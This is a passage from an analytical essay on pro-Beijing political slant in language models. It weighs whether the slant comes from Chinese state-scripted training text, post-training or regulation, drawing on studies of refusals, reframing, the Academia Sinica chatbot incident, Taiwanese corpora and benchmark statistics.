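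The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 59%, but its English answers about China were already very favourable, so the low score does not show balance. A gap between a model's answers in two languages can reveal a slant only if the slant affects one language more than the other. *Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by comparing different models' answers in the same language, and it found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

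### Questions from real users

Researchers wrote all of these questions, and few people ask a chatbot directly whether Mao was an autocrat, so Waight and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT's models by people who got free use in return for sharing what they typed. They estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations opened with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such requests, 46 asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, and 29 asked for information or an opinion. One user asked how to evaluate Li Keqiang, a former premier.

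The comparison used 822 WildChat requests that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from Zhihu and Baidu Zhidao, two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers ran each one in Chinese and in English translation. Every model tested again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The result makes it less likely that the researchers' choice of questions created the gap. It is weaker as a measure of what users see, because people who accept free access in exchange for their conversations are not typical, and some of them contributed many requests. The test also had no control topic. A Chinese request for an essay on party doctrine probably comes from someone who has to hand the essay in to a teacher or an employer in the PRC, and a model that has learned how such essays sound will write a loyal one. The English translation lacks most of the cues to that setting.

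### Does state media explain the difference?

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their findings could have another, possibly harmless, explanation. Their case rests on the findings together:

1. Official wording is common in Chinese training text, especially on politics.
2. Commercial models have trained on some of it.
3. Training on it makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government, mainly in Chinese.
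4. Commercial models are more favourable to that government in Chinese than in English.
5. State control of the media is the explanation that fits all of this best.

The claim that web training data contains Chinese state-scripted news is well supported, at least for CulturaX and similar datasets. The claim that commercial models were trained on official text is also well supported, though the phrase tests cannot show how much of it they were trained on or where it came from. The gap between Chinese and English answers is the best-supported finding, because it holds for human and machine judges, invented and real questions, and old and new models.

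The claim about what training does is weaker than it looks in the list. The experiment supports it for two small models under concentrated training. Applying it to commercial models means assuming that the effect survives dilution by other text, a different order of training and much heavier post-training. Nobody has measured whether it does, but it is plausible because official wording makes up such a large share of the Chinese text from which a model can learn about the party's leaders.

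That leaves the inference to the best explanation, which depends on how well the alternatives do. One obvious alternative is that people who write in Chinese think better of China's government than people who write in English, with or without scripts. Waight and colleagues describe separating this general sentiment from state influence as their main task. The web text in their experiment supports the alternative, since it raised the win rate after they had removed the official wording. But the web it came from was censored too, and deletion alone can tilt a corpus. The researchers' claim covers all state control of the media, including censorship, so the web-text result fits both explanations. The advantage of scripted over unscripted news is harder to explain by general sentiment.

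Post-training may also be a cause, especially if companies did most of it in English. The weaker effect after Chinese instructions suggests that a corpus introduces a slant and that post-training in the same language removes some of it. Fortune (2026) cites the Oversight Board's findings on refusals alongside this research as evidence that the problem extends beyond training data.

A model may also adjust its answers to its audience. A question in Simplified characters probably comes from someone in the PRC, and a model that has learned to please its users could give the answer such a person seems likely to want. It would still have needed Chinese text to learn what that answer is, but removing official articles from the corpus would not stop it from tailoring answers to its users, so the remedy would be different.

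The more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea fit the researchers' explanation, since China's official media treat both governments gently. They fit the general-sentiment explanation almost as well, at least for Russia. The lack of a clear pattern for Britain and the United States counts against a uniform change of tone. But Lim and Röttger found Llama-3.3 more positive in Chinese about both American and Chinese issues, so tone may matter more for some models than for others. The sixth study found models more favourable to governments in the local language where the press is less free. This also supports the researchers' explanation, because Chinese opinion cannot explain results from Turkmenistan.

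State control of the media very likely explains part of the gap. How much is unknown, and these studies could not have measured it. A direct test would train two models from scratch on the same multilingual corpus, one with the matching 3.1 million documents and one with other Chinese documents in their place, and give both the same post-training. If the gap between Chinese and English answers were only a tenth smaller in the second model, most of it would have other causes. Waight and colleagues point out that training many large models this way is too expensive for university researchers, though an AI company could afford it. The website's repeat on newer models does not answer the question either, because it reruns the tests of commercial models and not the training experiment.

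### Criticism and the question of intent

The paper has drawn little detailed published criticism so far. Repeat studies have answered the complaint about outdated models. The blog flyingpenguin also objects that the paper's criteria for state influence apply just as well to American national narratives in English-language text, such as flattering accounts of George Washington.

Flyingpenguin's objection is fair as a point about the baseline. Waight and colleagues call English a reasonable point of comparison because it dominates training corpora, but that is a reason to expect English answers to be stable, not neutral. A win for the Chinese-prompted answer shows only that it was the more favourable of the two. Waight and colleagues partly anticipate the objection by saying that their argument covers any institution large enough to fill the web with its wording, including companies and religious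 denominations. They add a small study of public health advice on vaccination as an example. But the objection does not explain the gap, since a patriotic slant about Washington in English would not make answers about Xi more favourable in Chinese.

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions than the evidence allows. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, tells readers to expect their chatbots to "parrot propaganda" and writes that investments in state-run media are paying off. The studies measured which of two answers was more favourable, and an answer can be more favourable without being propaganda. As for the investments, the researchers told Good Authority's readers that they had no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models in the past. The scripted articles date from as early as 2012, ten years before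 ChatGPT, and were written for newspaper readers.

The researchers worry that governments will now try to influence models through their training data. They also worry about what they call laundering, where a chatbot repeats a claim from Xinhua to people who, unlike Xinhua's own readers, don't know whose news it is. They expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little training text and few speakers elsewhere. Beijing clearly meets the first two conditions. Chinese has plenty of text and is also the language of Taiwan, but Taiwan has only about 23 million people, and most of the text available to a developer there who wants a model fluent in Mandarin comes from the mainland.

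## A Taiwanese chatbot that gave mainland China's answers

A lab in Taipei ran into this shortage of local text in October 2023. Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online on a Friday and took it down the following Monday. When users asked the date of National Day, it answered 1 October, the anniversary of the PRC's founding, instead of Taiwan's 10 October. Radio Free Asia, which is funded by the US government, reported in *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) that the chatbot also named Xi Jinping as the national leader and the PRC's anthem as the national anthem. It gave its nationality as Chinese and its makers as two laboratories in Shanghai.

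The academy replied that the chatbot was the work of individual researchers and not an official product. Ting and Chung (2023), in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, report that the researcher in charge had not designed it for questions about the anthem, the national day or the constitution, and blamed "hallucinations", the term for false statements that a model makes up. That explains little, because a model that was making things up would get the country wrong in different ways, and this one kept giving the PRC's answers. The academy's president, James Liao, said more specifically that a researcher in a hurry had taken data in Simplified characters, converted it to Traditional and put the result online for the public to help test.

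### The training data

The conversion is therefore well established, but accounts differ on what the lab converted. According to Ting and Chung, the academy's own list consists mainly of Traditional Chinese Wikipedia, abstracts of Taiwanese theses and material from the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), a mainland-led project that publishes example instructions and answers for post-training. Global Voices, a network of citizen journalists, says the lab converted COIG-PC and dolly-15K, and calls both datasets mainland Chinese. But dolly-15K is an English dataset from the American company Databricks, so the lab presumably used a Chinese translation.

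COIG and COIG-PC are different collections. *COIG-CQIA* (2024), a later dataset paper, lists COIG-PC as 321 million examples of language-processing tasks and COIG as 178,000 instructions. Only COIG has a part devoted to values, so if the lab used COIG-PC alone, it imported no examples written to teach values.

According to Radio Free Asia, the lab also built the chatbot partly on Atom-7B, a mainland Chinese model, and partly on Llama 2. Llama中文社区's model card, *Atom-7B*, describes a version of Llama 2 further pretrained on a large amount of Chinese text, including news, blogs, encyclopedias and official announcements. Lee Yuh-jye, a researcher at the academy, later told the Taipei Times that the problem came from Chinese web content the chatbot had absorbed through Llama 2. But Llama 2 itself was trained on very little Chinese text, so Atom-7B and the converted instructions are more likely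 sources.

### Why converting the script was not enough

Here is what a simple character-by-character conversion does to a sentence about the national day:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Mainland original | 国庆节是10月1日 |
| After conversion | 國慶節是10月1日 |
| What a Taiwanese writer would put | 國慶日是10月10日 |

The converted sentence looks Taiwanese, but it still uses the usual mainland word for the holiday, which ends in "festival" (節) where Taiwan's ends in "day" (日). Liu Yu-cheng, a sociologist at Soochow University in Taipei, said of the chatbot in an interview for *AI的價值觀* (陳, 2023) that China's preferred wording remains after conversion. Better converters, which have lists of regional words, would correct the holiday's name but rightly leave the date alone, because the sentence is true of the PRC. No converter is supposed to change which country a text is about or what its author thinks, and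 "*tongyi* of the motherland" means the same in either script.

Converting Simplified text to Traditional characters can even make things worse, because it removes a clue that the model could have used. Suppose a corpus has 100 Taiwanese sentences that give the national day as 10 October and 300 mainland sentences that give it as 1 October. If each group keeps its own script, a model can learn to answer 10 October after Traditional characters and 1 October after Simplified ones. If a developer converts the mainland sentences and nothing else in the text tells the groups apart, the loss is lowest when the model gives 1 October a probability of 75%, even when the user is in Taipei.

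Training on Simplified news also shifted Llama 2's answers in Traditional characters, so keeping the scripts apart would not have solved the whole problem. Developers could instead leave mainland text out, but Eric Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Artificial Intelligence Association, told the Taipei Times that they may then have too little text, which makes a model less versatile and more likely to invent answers.

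### Facts, identity and values

Most of the chatbot's answers were correct statements about the wrong country. The answer to "Who is our country's leader?" depends on which country "our" refers to, and the chatbot answered as if it meant the PRC. An American chatbot that told a Canadian that the national holiday is 4 July would be making the same kind of mistake, and few people would read that as patriotism. Two Taiwanese politicians, however, saw the affair as a political threat. Fan Yun, a legislator from the ruling party, called it "an issue of cognitive warfare", and a politician from the opposition Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with Beijing, worried that data smuggled in during development could be more dangerous than TikTok.

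*Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which describes the COIG project, shows how such facts can enter a model without any political message. The researchers took about 63,500 instructions from exams such as the PRC's college entrance and civil service tests, with politics and history among the main subjects. In such exams, the correct date for National Day is 1 October. A separate values part of the dataset has 3,000 examples that software generated from 50 hand-picked ones, mostly from ethics textbooks and exams. The researchers excluded political propaganda and disputed claims when they chose the 50. They also added 19,470 examples specific to users in China. A propaganda filter would remove slogans but not the date of a public holiday.

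The chatbot's account of its own origins probably came from example dialogues in which a Shanghai chatbot introduced itself. This accident is common, because a model trained on another model's replies can also learn that model's name and maker. The account suggests why the answers were so consistent, since calling Xi Jinping "our country's leader" fits a chatbot that describes itself as living on a server in Shanghai.

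*Taiwan ‘self-developed’ AI language model says ‘the island belongs to China’* (2023), an article in the Communist Party-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the chatbot answered "China" when asked which country Taiwan belongs to. The newspaper's Chinese-language report adds that the chatbot answered yes when asked whether Taiwan is China's, and that it replied "the People's Republic of China" after the reporter narrowed the range of words it could choose from. These answers are some evidence of a stance, because they match Beijing's position on a live dispute and were consistent across two wordings of the question. However, the first question assumes that Taiwan belongs to some country, and the second invites a yes.

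No user in the reported exchanges asked the chatbot for a judgement, such as whether one-party rule works well or how Taiwan should respond to military pressure, and the chatbot was available only for a long weekend. The case is good evidence that instruction data can still pass on a country's facts and a model's identity after being converted to another script, but it leaves open whether the data can also pass on values.

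### *Boluo* and *fengli*

Vocabulary is easier to test than values. *Characterizing Bias*, a benchmark from 2025, asks models to name a thing from its definition. Given the definition of a pineapple, a model should answer *boluo* (菠萝), the mainland word, when the question is in Simplified characters, and *fengli* (鳳梨), the Taiwanese word, when it is in Traditional ones. The benchmark covers 110 such pairs. It counts a mainland word in Traditional characters, such as 鼠標 for a computer mouse instead of Taiwan's 滑鼠, as "misaligned" rather than wrong, so it detects mainland vocabulary that remains after Simplified text is converted to Traditional.

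GPT-4o got the pineapple right in both scripts. Qwen-1.5, from the mainland company Alibaba, was right in Simplified but answered "papaya" in Traditional, while Taiwan-LLM, a model made for Taiwan, was wrong in both. When asked about all 110 items in Traditional characters, the models gave the mainland word in at least 3 of 15 trials for an average of 37.5 items. They answered Simplified questions with a Taiwanese word that often for an average of only 4.4 items. All 11 models made the first mistake more than the second. All except Breeze, another model built for Traditional Chinese, were also correct significantly more often in Simplified.

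From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct answers from OpenAI's models stayed about the same in Traditional characters but rose in Simplified. The test ended in May 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap has since closed.

The researchers suspected that Taiwanese words are too rare in the training text. Because the companies' corpora are unpublished, they counted the words in nine public ones instead: three in Simplified characters, five in Traditional and one mixed. In the Traditional corpora, the Taiwanese word was far more common than its mainland counterpart for the items that models usually got right. For the items where models wrongly used the mainland word, that word made up a much larger share of the combined count. A developer who collects Traditional-character pages may therefore still have few examples of the Taiwanese words that models tend to get wrong.

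This is a correlation, and the Taiwanese words may be rare for several reasons. Some of the mainland words may have come from converted pages, and others from Taiwanese writers who had borrowed them. A direct test would be to add sentences containing the missing Taiwanese words to a model's training data and see whether its answers changed.

A second task in the same benchmark gives a reason not to read politics into these results. The models had to pick the most promising employee from 20 names, half of them typical of the mainland and half of Taiwan. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often. The researchers found that the popularity of the names mostly did not explain this. They suspect that the models prefer certain characters, and that the way software splits the two scripts into tokens also matters. A model can evidently favour mainland words for fruit and Taiwanese names for employees,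 and we can't infer from either preference what it will write about sovereignty.

### Twenty statements in three language forms

An early study did ask about sovereignty. In 2024, Lin and Fan's *Unveiling Language-Driven Political Stances in Large Language Models* tested eight small open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 20 statements about China and cross-strait relations. GPT-4o drafted the statements and people revised them. Each model had to agree or disagree with each statement, and Lin and Fan marked whether its answer was closer to Beijing's official position or further from it.

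| Model | Developed in | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Mainland | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | Mainland | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | Mainland | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Mainland | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| TAIDE-LX-7B | Taiwan | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Llama-3-Taiwan-8B | Taiwan | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Breeze-7B | Taiwan | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | United States | 3 | 3 | 2 |

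The numbers show how many of 20 answers sided with Beijing. GLM-4-9B changed the most, from 12 in Simplified characters to 3 in English, while Llama 3.1 hardly changed. InternLM was often neutral or refused to answer, and Lin and Fan leave those responses out of their percentages. Its 75% alignment with Beijing in English therefore represents three out of only four answers counted.

The paper reports a statistically significant effect of language (p = 0.013). A standard chi-squared test on GLM-4's counts alone gives almost exactly that value. But GLM-4 had the largest shift of eight models, and if language had no effect on any of them, at least one would still show a shift that large about one time in ten.

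The overall pattern is more convincing to me than any single model.

Seven of the eight models sided with Beijing more often when prompted in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, and Llama did so equally often in both. If the script made no difference, seven shifts in the same direction would be as unlikely as seven coin tosses all landing the same way. This gives some support to Ko's untested suspicion that Simplified prompts would bring answers closer to Beijing's. But the models all answered the same 20 statements, so a few statements that read differently in the two versions could have shifted several models at once.

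Taiwan's government funded TAIDE, short for Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, partly to resist mainland influence, but in the table it sided with Beijing on 8 to 11 statements, compared with Llama's 2 or 3. Across the three language forms, it sided with Beijing in 28 of 60 answers, close to what a model would score by guessing, so it may have understood the task poorly. It may also have tended to agree with whatever it read. Lin and Fan had to change its English prompt because the model had returned blanks. The comparison still shows that local text and official backing don't guarantee answers far from Beijing's.

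### TAIDE and the government's corpus

The government had started TAIDE in April 2023, six months before the academy's chatbot went online. TAIDE's developers further trained Meta's Llama models on text from Taiwanese government bodies, newspapers, universities and publishers. They released the first model for general use in April 2024. Project slides from that year list Taiwanese usage, knowledge, culture and "Taiwan values" among the aims of the training. Yang reports in *NSTC releases new AI language model* that the science council praised the developer of a later version for finishing its tests in four days.

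By May 2025 the project seemed to have stopped. AmCham Taiwan's *Driving AI Sovereignty in the Face of DeepSeek Rivalry* quotes the head of a Taiwanese cloud company and cites other sources who described TAIDE as stalled or "suspended". It attributes some of the model's limits to its reliance on government text. The developers did not answer the magazine's questions. A year later, work had apparently resumed. 何 (2026), in *台灣發展本土AI築數位防線 日本攜輝達建產業專屬模型*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Taiwan was actively developing TAIDE on an open-source base with local data, as a defence against the influence of mainland content.

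Other developers have had the same idea. Lin Yen-ting, who helped build the TAME model at National Taiwan University, told AmCham's magazine that Chinese-language web data is "dominated" by China and that information about Taiwan gets buried in it. Lin's remedy is to pick out the Taiwanese material and train the model on it again. TAME's training text totaled 500 billion tokens.

In December 2025 the digital ministry opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus, a public collection of text with clear permission for use. 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫 數發部擴增民間內容* (2026) put it at about 5,000 datasets and more than 2 billion tokens in late summer, with 59 applicants, including the computer maker Asus. 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026) reported that by December 2026 it had 6.5 billion tokens from more than 200 government bodies, up from 600 million at the start. One group has trained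 small models on the corpus to improve their handling of Taiwanese usage, and a company has used local text to build a Traditional Chinese model for legal, security and financial work.

The corpus is still limited by its size, about a thousandth of CulturaX's, but its contents matter more for political vocabulary. More than half of the tokens, about 3.5 billion, come from the environment ministry's research on subjects such as water quality and climate. The culture ministry contributed literary yearbooks and local history, the public Taiwanese-language television channel contributed transcripts, and 中央社's *數發部偕客委會新增客語語料 充實本土AI訓練基礎* (2026) reports about 20 million tokens of Hakka material. A model can learn from environmental reports how people in Taiwan write and what they call their ministries, but those reports contain little about *tongyi*.

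Most of this text is also official. Ministries in Taipei use their government's names for things, and a model trained on their reports will learn those names just as another model learns Xinhua's. The corpus has no party scripts that newspapers must print, which is an important difference, but it still under-represents the arguments people in Taiwan have with their government and one another.

The ministry's announcement describes how much text it has collected and who uses it, but no test of whether training on that text changes a model's stance. Published before-and-after tests of local text are hard to find for TAIDE too. Comparing Llama-3-Taiwan with Llama 3.1 in Lin and Fan's table can't isolate the effect of local text, because the models differ in base version and post-training. Their scores are also within two answers of each other. A proper test would start from one open model, train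 one copy on the government corpus and another on the same amount of converted mainland text, and give both the same post-training. Asking each copy about pineapples and sovereignty, in both scripts, would show whether a model can learn to write *fengli* without changing its political stance.

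## DeepSeek and other models made in China: corpus or deliberate training?

Developers in mainland China train their models on a great deal of text from the PRC, and the law requires them to control what those models write about politics. Their models can therefore help test the main alternative to the corpus explanation, that developers and regulators shape political answers directly. There is little doubt that the answers lean towards Beijing. In 2025 inspectors in Taiwan examined DeepSeek and four other Chinese chatbots and reported, according to the Taipei Times, that they tended to take a pro-China stance. It is harder to tell whether the models learned that stance from their training text or developers taught it afterwards.

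### What the rules require

China was among the first countries to regulate generative AI. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the main rules, the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Under Article 17, a company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Companies completed this process for 238 services in 2024. Officials also audit how models respond to politically sensitive questions.

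The rules cover training text as well as answers. Companies must use lawful data and retrain a model that produces banned content. Under a technical standard from February 2024, they should reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. During a campaign in 2025, the internet regulator reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable sources and set strict standards for collecting web pages. The state also supplies text. People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, has been assembling a "mainstream values" corpus for training models.

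These measures make it harder to distinguish the effects of the corpus from those of deliberate training. If a company drops a website from its training data because the regulator objects to it, the model learns a slant from its corpus, but somebody chose that slant. Experiments on a finished model can at best separate what it learned in pretraining from what its developer added later through post-training or filters. They can't show why the developer chose the pretraining text.

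### Refusals

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that the PRC had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

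A corpus alone is unlikely to produce so many refusals, because news stories and encyclopedia entries rarely contain an apology for being unable to discuss their subject. A model trained on no text about a dissident is more likely to produce a false answer than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Gaps in a censored corpus could explain that answer, but an apology probably comes from post-training or a filter. DeepSeek also declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest this may be because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao.

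All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as the corpus explanation predicts. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. English text about Chinese dissidents is plentiful, so a Chinese model that refuses to discuss them in English probably has the information and has learned not to give it.

On the 30 questions about less sensitive topics, the Chinese and American models differed much less. Pan and Xu conclude that training data, market demand and technical ability can't fully explain the overall gap. The comparison rules out a general lack of ability, but it is weaker evidence against the corpus explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed that these topics were less sensitive by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them, and a censored corpus has plenty of text on such topics too.

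The version of ChatGLM in the test predates the Interim Measures, and it refused far less often than the other three Chinese models. That would make sense if the rules caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

### From refusal to reframing

A count of refusals misses answers that are fluent but follow the official line. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* counts the two separately, in 21,708 answers from seven Chinese models and two Western ones. The researchers showed the models politically sensitive images or named the subjects in text. They had Claude Opus 4.7 label an answer "state-aligned" if its framing favoured the government's narrative over a list of documented facts. One such answer described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue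 as a "military parade". A search for the usual words of refusal would have found only 4.6% of the state-aligned answers.

The most striking result comes from four successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen:

| | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9.0% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| State-aligned | 4.8% | 7.2% | 21.4% | 33.0% |
| Median length of answer (characters) | 203 | 328 | 893 | 806 |

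The 2024 technical standard may have encouraged this change. It lists questions that a model should refuse, but it also requires tests on ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system and history. A model may refuse no more than 5% of these. To meet both requirements, a developer needs a model that gives acceptable answers on political subjects instead of avoiding them.

Other explanations are possible. Longer answers are more likely to contain a state-aligned phrase, although the share of answers containing one rose again between the last two versions while answers became slightly shorter. Newer models may also recognise more of the people and events in the pictures, and a model can't reframe a dissident it doesn't recognise. The four versions also differ in size, and the last has a new architecture.

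Unlike in Pan and Xu's study, the language of the prompt mattered about as much as where the model came from. The Chinese models gave state-aligned answers to 18.7% of Chinese prompts and 7.1% of English ones, compared with 6.4% and 1.6% for the two Western models. The Western models were almost as state-aligned in Chinese as the Chinese models were in English. The gap between the two groups also depends on who rates the answers. State-aligned framing was 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models' answers as in the Western models' by Claude's ratings, but 1.6 times as common by those of GPT-5.5 and the human raters.

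The researchers argue that training data alone is an unlikely cause because the gap between Chinese and Western models was largest on sensitive images. But a corpus effect should be strongest on political subjects too, because official wording is concentrated in web text about political leaders and institutions. The researchers accept that a difference between languages within one model can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

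Their labeling also favors one side on questions that documented facts can't settle. They counted an answer that called the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province" as state-aligned because it replaced one name with another. That wording is Beijing's, but the flag's usual name also implies a position on Taiwan's status.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high

The studies so far asked about subjects that Chinese developers have good reason to prepare for. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, asked mostly about everyday matters. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, turned 1,200 news stories into general questions without names, places or dates. A story about factory layoffs, for instance, would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. DeepSeek-R1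 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered every question in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o then labelled answers it judged to contain Chinese state propaganda or to frame the United States negatively.

| Answers labelled, out of 1,200 | Simplified | Traditional | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 29 | 1 |
| Propaganda, o3-mini-high | 58 | 19 | 2 |
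| Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 29 | 5 |
| Anti-US, o3-mini-high | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The language of the question affected the amount of propaganda far more than the choice of model did. Both models' propaganda counts fell by about two-thirds when the questions were in Traditional rather than Simplified characters, and almost to zero when they were in English. OpenAI does not train its models to satisfy Chinese regulators, so the obvious candidate to explain o3-mini-high's pattern is Chinese training text. The difference between the two models is only just statistically significant in Simplified characters (p ≈ 0.04) and not significant in Traditional ones (p ≈ 0.15).

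This helps reconcile the result with Pan and Xu's. Questions about dissidents and protests trigger whatever a Chinese developer has added to satisfy the rules, so the developer's country matters most. A question about corporate downsizing triggers little of this, and the remaining slant looks similar in an American model.

The anti-US labels differ in that only DeepSeek-R1 received any. DeepSeek may have trained the model that way or used different Chinese text from OpenAI, or OpenAI may have trained such criticism out of its own model. GPT-4o, the judge, is also an OpenAI model and may fail to notice biases it shares with o3-mini-high. Whatever the cause, the labels appeared mainly on Chinese answers. R1's 1,200 English answers received only five, far fewer than would be expected if DeepSeek had set out to make the model hostile to the United States in every language.

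DeepSeek-R1 also used more official vocabulary that wasn't in the questions. Huang and colleagues compared the terms in the questions and answers and found that it introduced 13 PRC terms when asked in Simplified characters and nine when asked in Traditional, while o3-mini-high introduced two in each case. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered Traditional questions in Simplified characters, which may have raised its count for those questions.

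The labels are rough. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 out of 3 on any of five criteria, one of which was formulaic language and slogans. Chinese official phrases are easier to recognise in Chinese than in English paraphrase, so some of the drop between the columns may reflect fewer recognisable phrases. One person checked 60 of the propaganda labels for each model and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them for DeepSeek-R1 and 97% for o3-mini-high.

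### Western models in two Chinese scripts

If Chinese text can produce this slant without Chinese regulation, other Western models should show it too. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested seven of them, leaving out Chinese models because those may have explicit political controls. They define "censorship bias" as the slant a model acquires by training on text that censors, or writers fearing censorship, have altered or cut. They confirmed that such text is easy to collect by finding 325 of 326 websites of Chinese government bodies and state media in Common Crawl.

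The prompts asked each model to "tell me about" a topic, once in Simplified and once in Traditional characters, and were otherwise identically worded. The 1,147 test topics included censored keywords and political prisoners. Another 491 topics, random nouns with no political content, served as a control. In one example, ChatGPT's Simplified-character answer about the Uyghurs ended by mentioning "some tense relations" with Han people, while its Traditional-character answer accused the Chinese government of genocide.

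Ahmed and colleagues compared how often the models refused, how opinionated their answers were, how closely the answers resembled censored text, and which adjectives appeared with the subjects. To measure resemblance, they trained a classifier to tell Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

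With Chinese prompts, 17 of the 28 comparisons (seven models on four measures) showed a significant difference for the test subjects, compared with eight of 28 for the random nouns. This contrast supports censorship bias, but the test set was more than twice as large as the set of random nouns, so a difference of the same size was easier to detect.

Some of the 17 differences also go in the opposite direction from the one expected. Ahmed and colleagues counted any significant gap in refusals as evidence, but the models together refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times) than in Simplified (7,850). The classifier likewise labelled more of the two Claude models' answers as censored in Traditional than in Simplified. The clearest results are for GPT-4o, which showed the expected pattern on all four measures.

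Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that cultural differences and unequal amounts of text in the two scripts could contribute.

### Ko's Taiwan benchmark

A result from Ko's February 2026 study seemed to contradict the corpus explanation. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and in English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?" The pass criteria are based on Taipei's position on sovereignty, so a failing answer departs from that position but is not necessarily false.

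Ko summarises the results with two measures:

language bias score = (passes in Chinese − passes in English) ÷ 10

quality-adjusted consistency = share of questions with the same result in both languages × the lower of the two pass rates

Claude Opus 4.5 passed eight of ten questions in Chinese and all ten in English, so its language bias score is −0.2. Its results in the two languages matched on eight questions, and its lower pass rate was 80%, so its quality-adjusted consistency is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Qwen3 Max failed every question in both languages. Its language bias score is 0 and its raw consistency is 100%, but its quality-adjusted consistency is 0 because its pass rate is 0.

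The adjustment stops a model from getting credit for failing consistently, but it also builds Ko's political standard into the measure. A model that always took Taipei's side would score 1, while one that always took Beijing's would score 0, even though both would be equally consistent. If a researcher in Beijing reversed the pass criteria, the two scores would swap.

Ko first reported that DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English, a language bias score of +0.4. This was surprising because official wording is far more common in Chinese text than in English, so a model that simply reflected its corpus should do worse in Chinese. Ko suggested that DeepSeek's developers might have trained the model to spread propaganda to foreigners.

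Four questions are very little evidence for a difference, let alone a motive. The relevant statistical test ignores questions with the same result in both languages and asks whether the rest lean one way more than coin tosses would. At best for Ko's case, exactly four questions differed and DeepSeek passed all four in Chinese only:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

If language made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would therefore occur about one time in eight. If the single English pass was on a question that DeepSeek failed in Chinese, then six questions differed, five of them in the same direction, and that probability rises to 0.22. The approximate formula behind Ko's published p-values would give 0.046 for the best case, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but it is unreliable with so few questions. Ko also tested 17 models, which makes it more likely that at least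 one would show a gap by chance.

Even a real gap would not prove intent. The developer could have given the model more post-training on Taiwan in English, or the English answers could have contained more of the phrases that automatically fail an answer under Ko's rules. A campaign aimed at foreigners should also have affected other Chinese models, but MiniMax M2 passed five questions in Chinese and six in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed one in each. In Huang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1's English answers contained almost no propaganda, though the questions were much less pointed. To show intent, Ko would need internal instructions or the training examples.

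In a revised version of the paper, the gap has disappeared, and DeepSeek Chat passes one question in each language. Ko now attributes its results to uniform censorship built into the model instead of foreign propaganda. GPT-5.2, which had perfect scores in the other version, passes seven questions in each language. At least eight of the 17 models have equal scores in Chinese and English, so the abstract's statement that 15 show language bias can't refer to differences in score.

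Uniform censorship is a more plausible explanation, but equal scores near zero are also weak evidence for it. A model that fails nine out of ten questions in English can hardly do much worse in Chinese, so the test could not detect a further effect of the corpus.

### Separating the corpus from post-training

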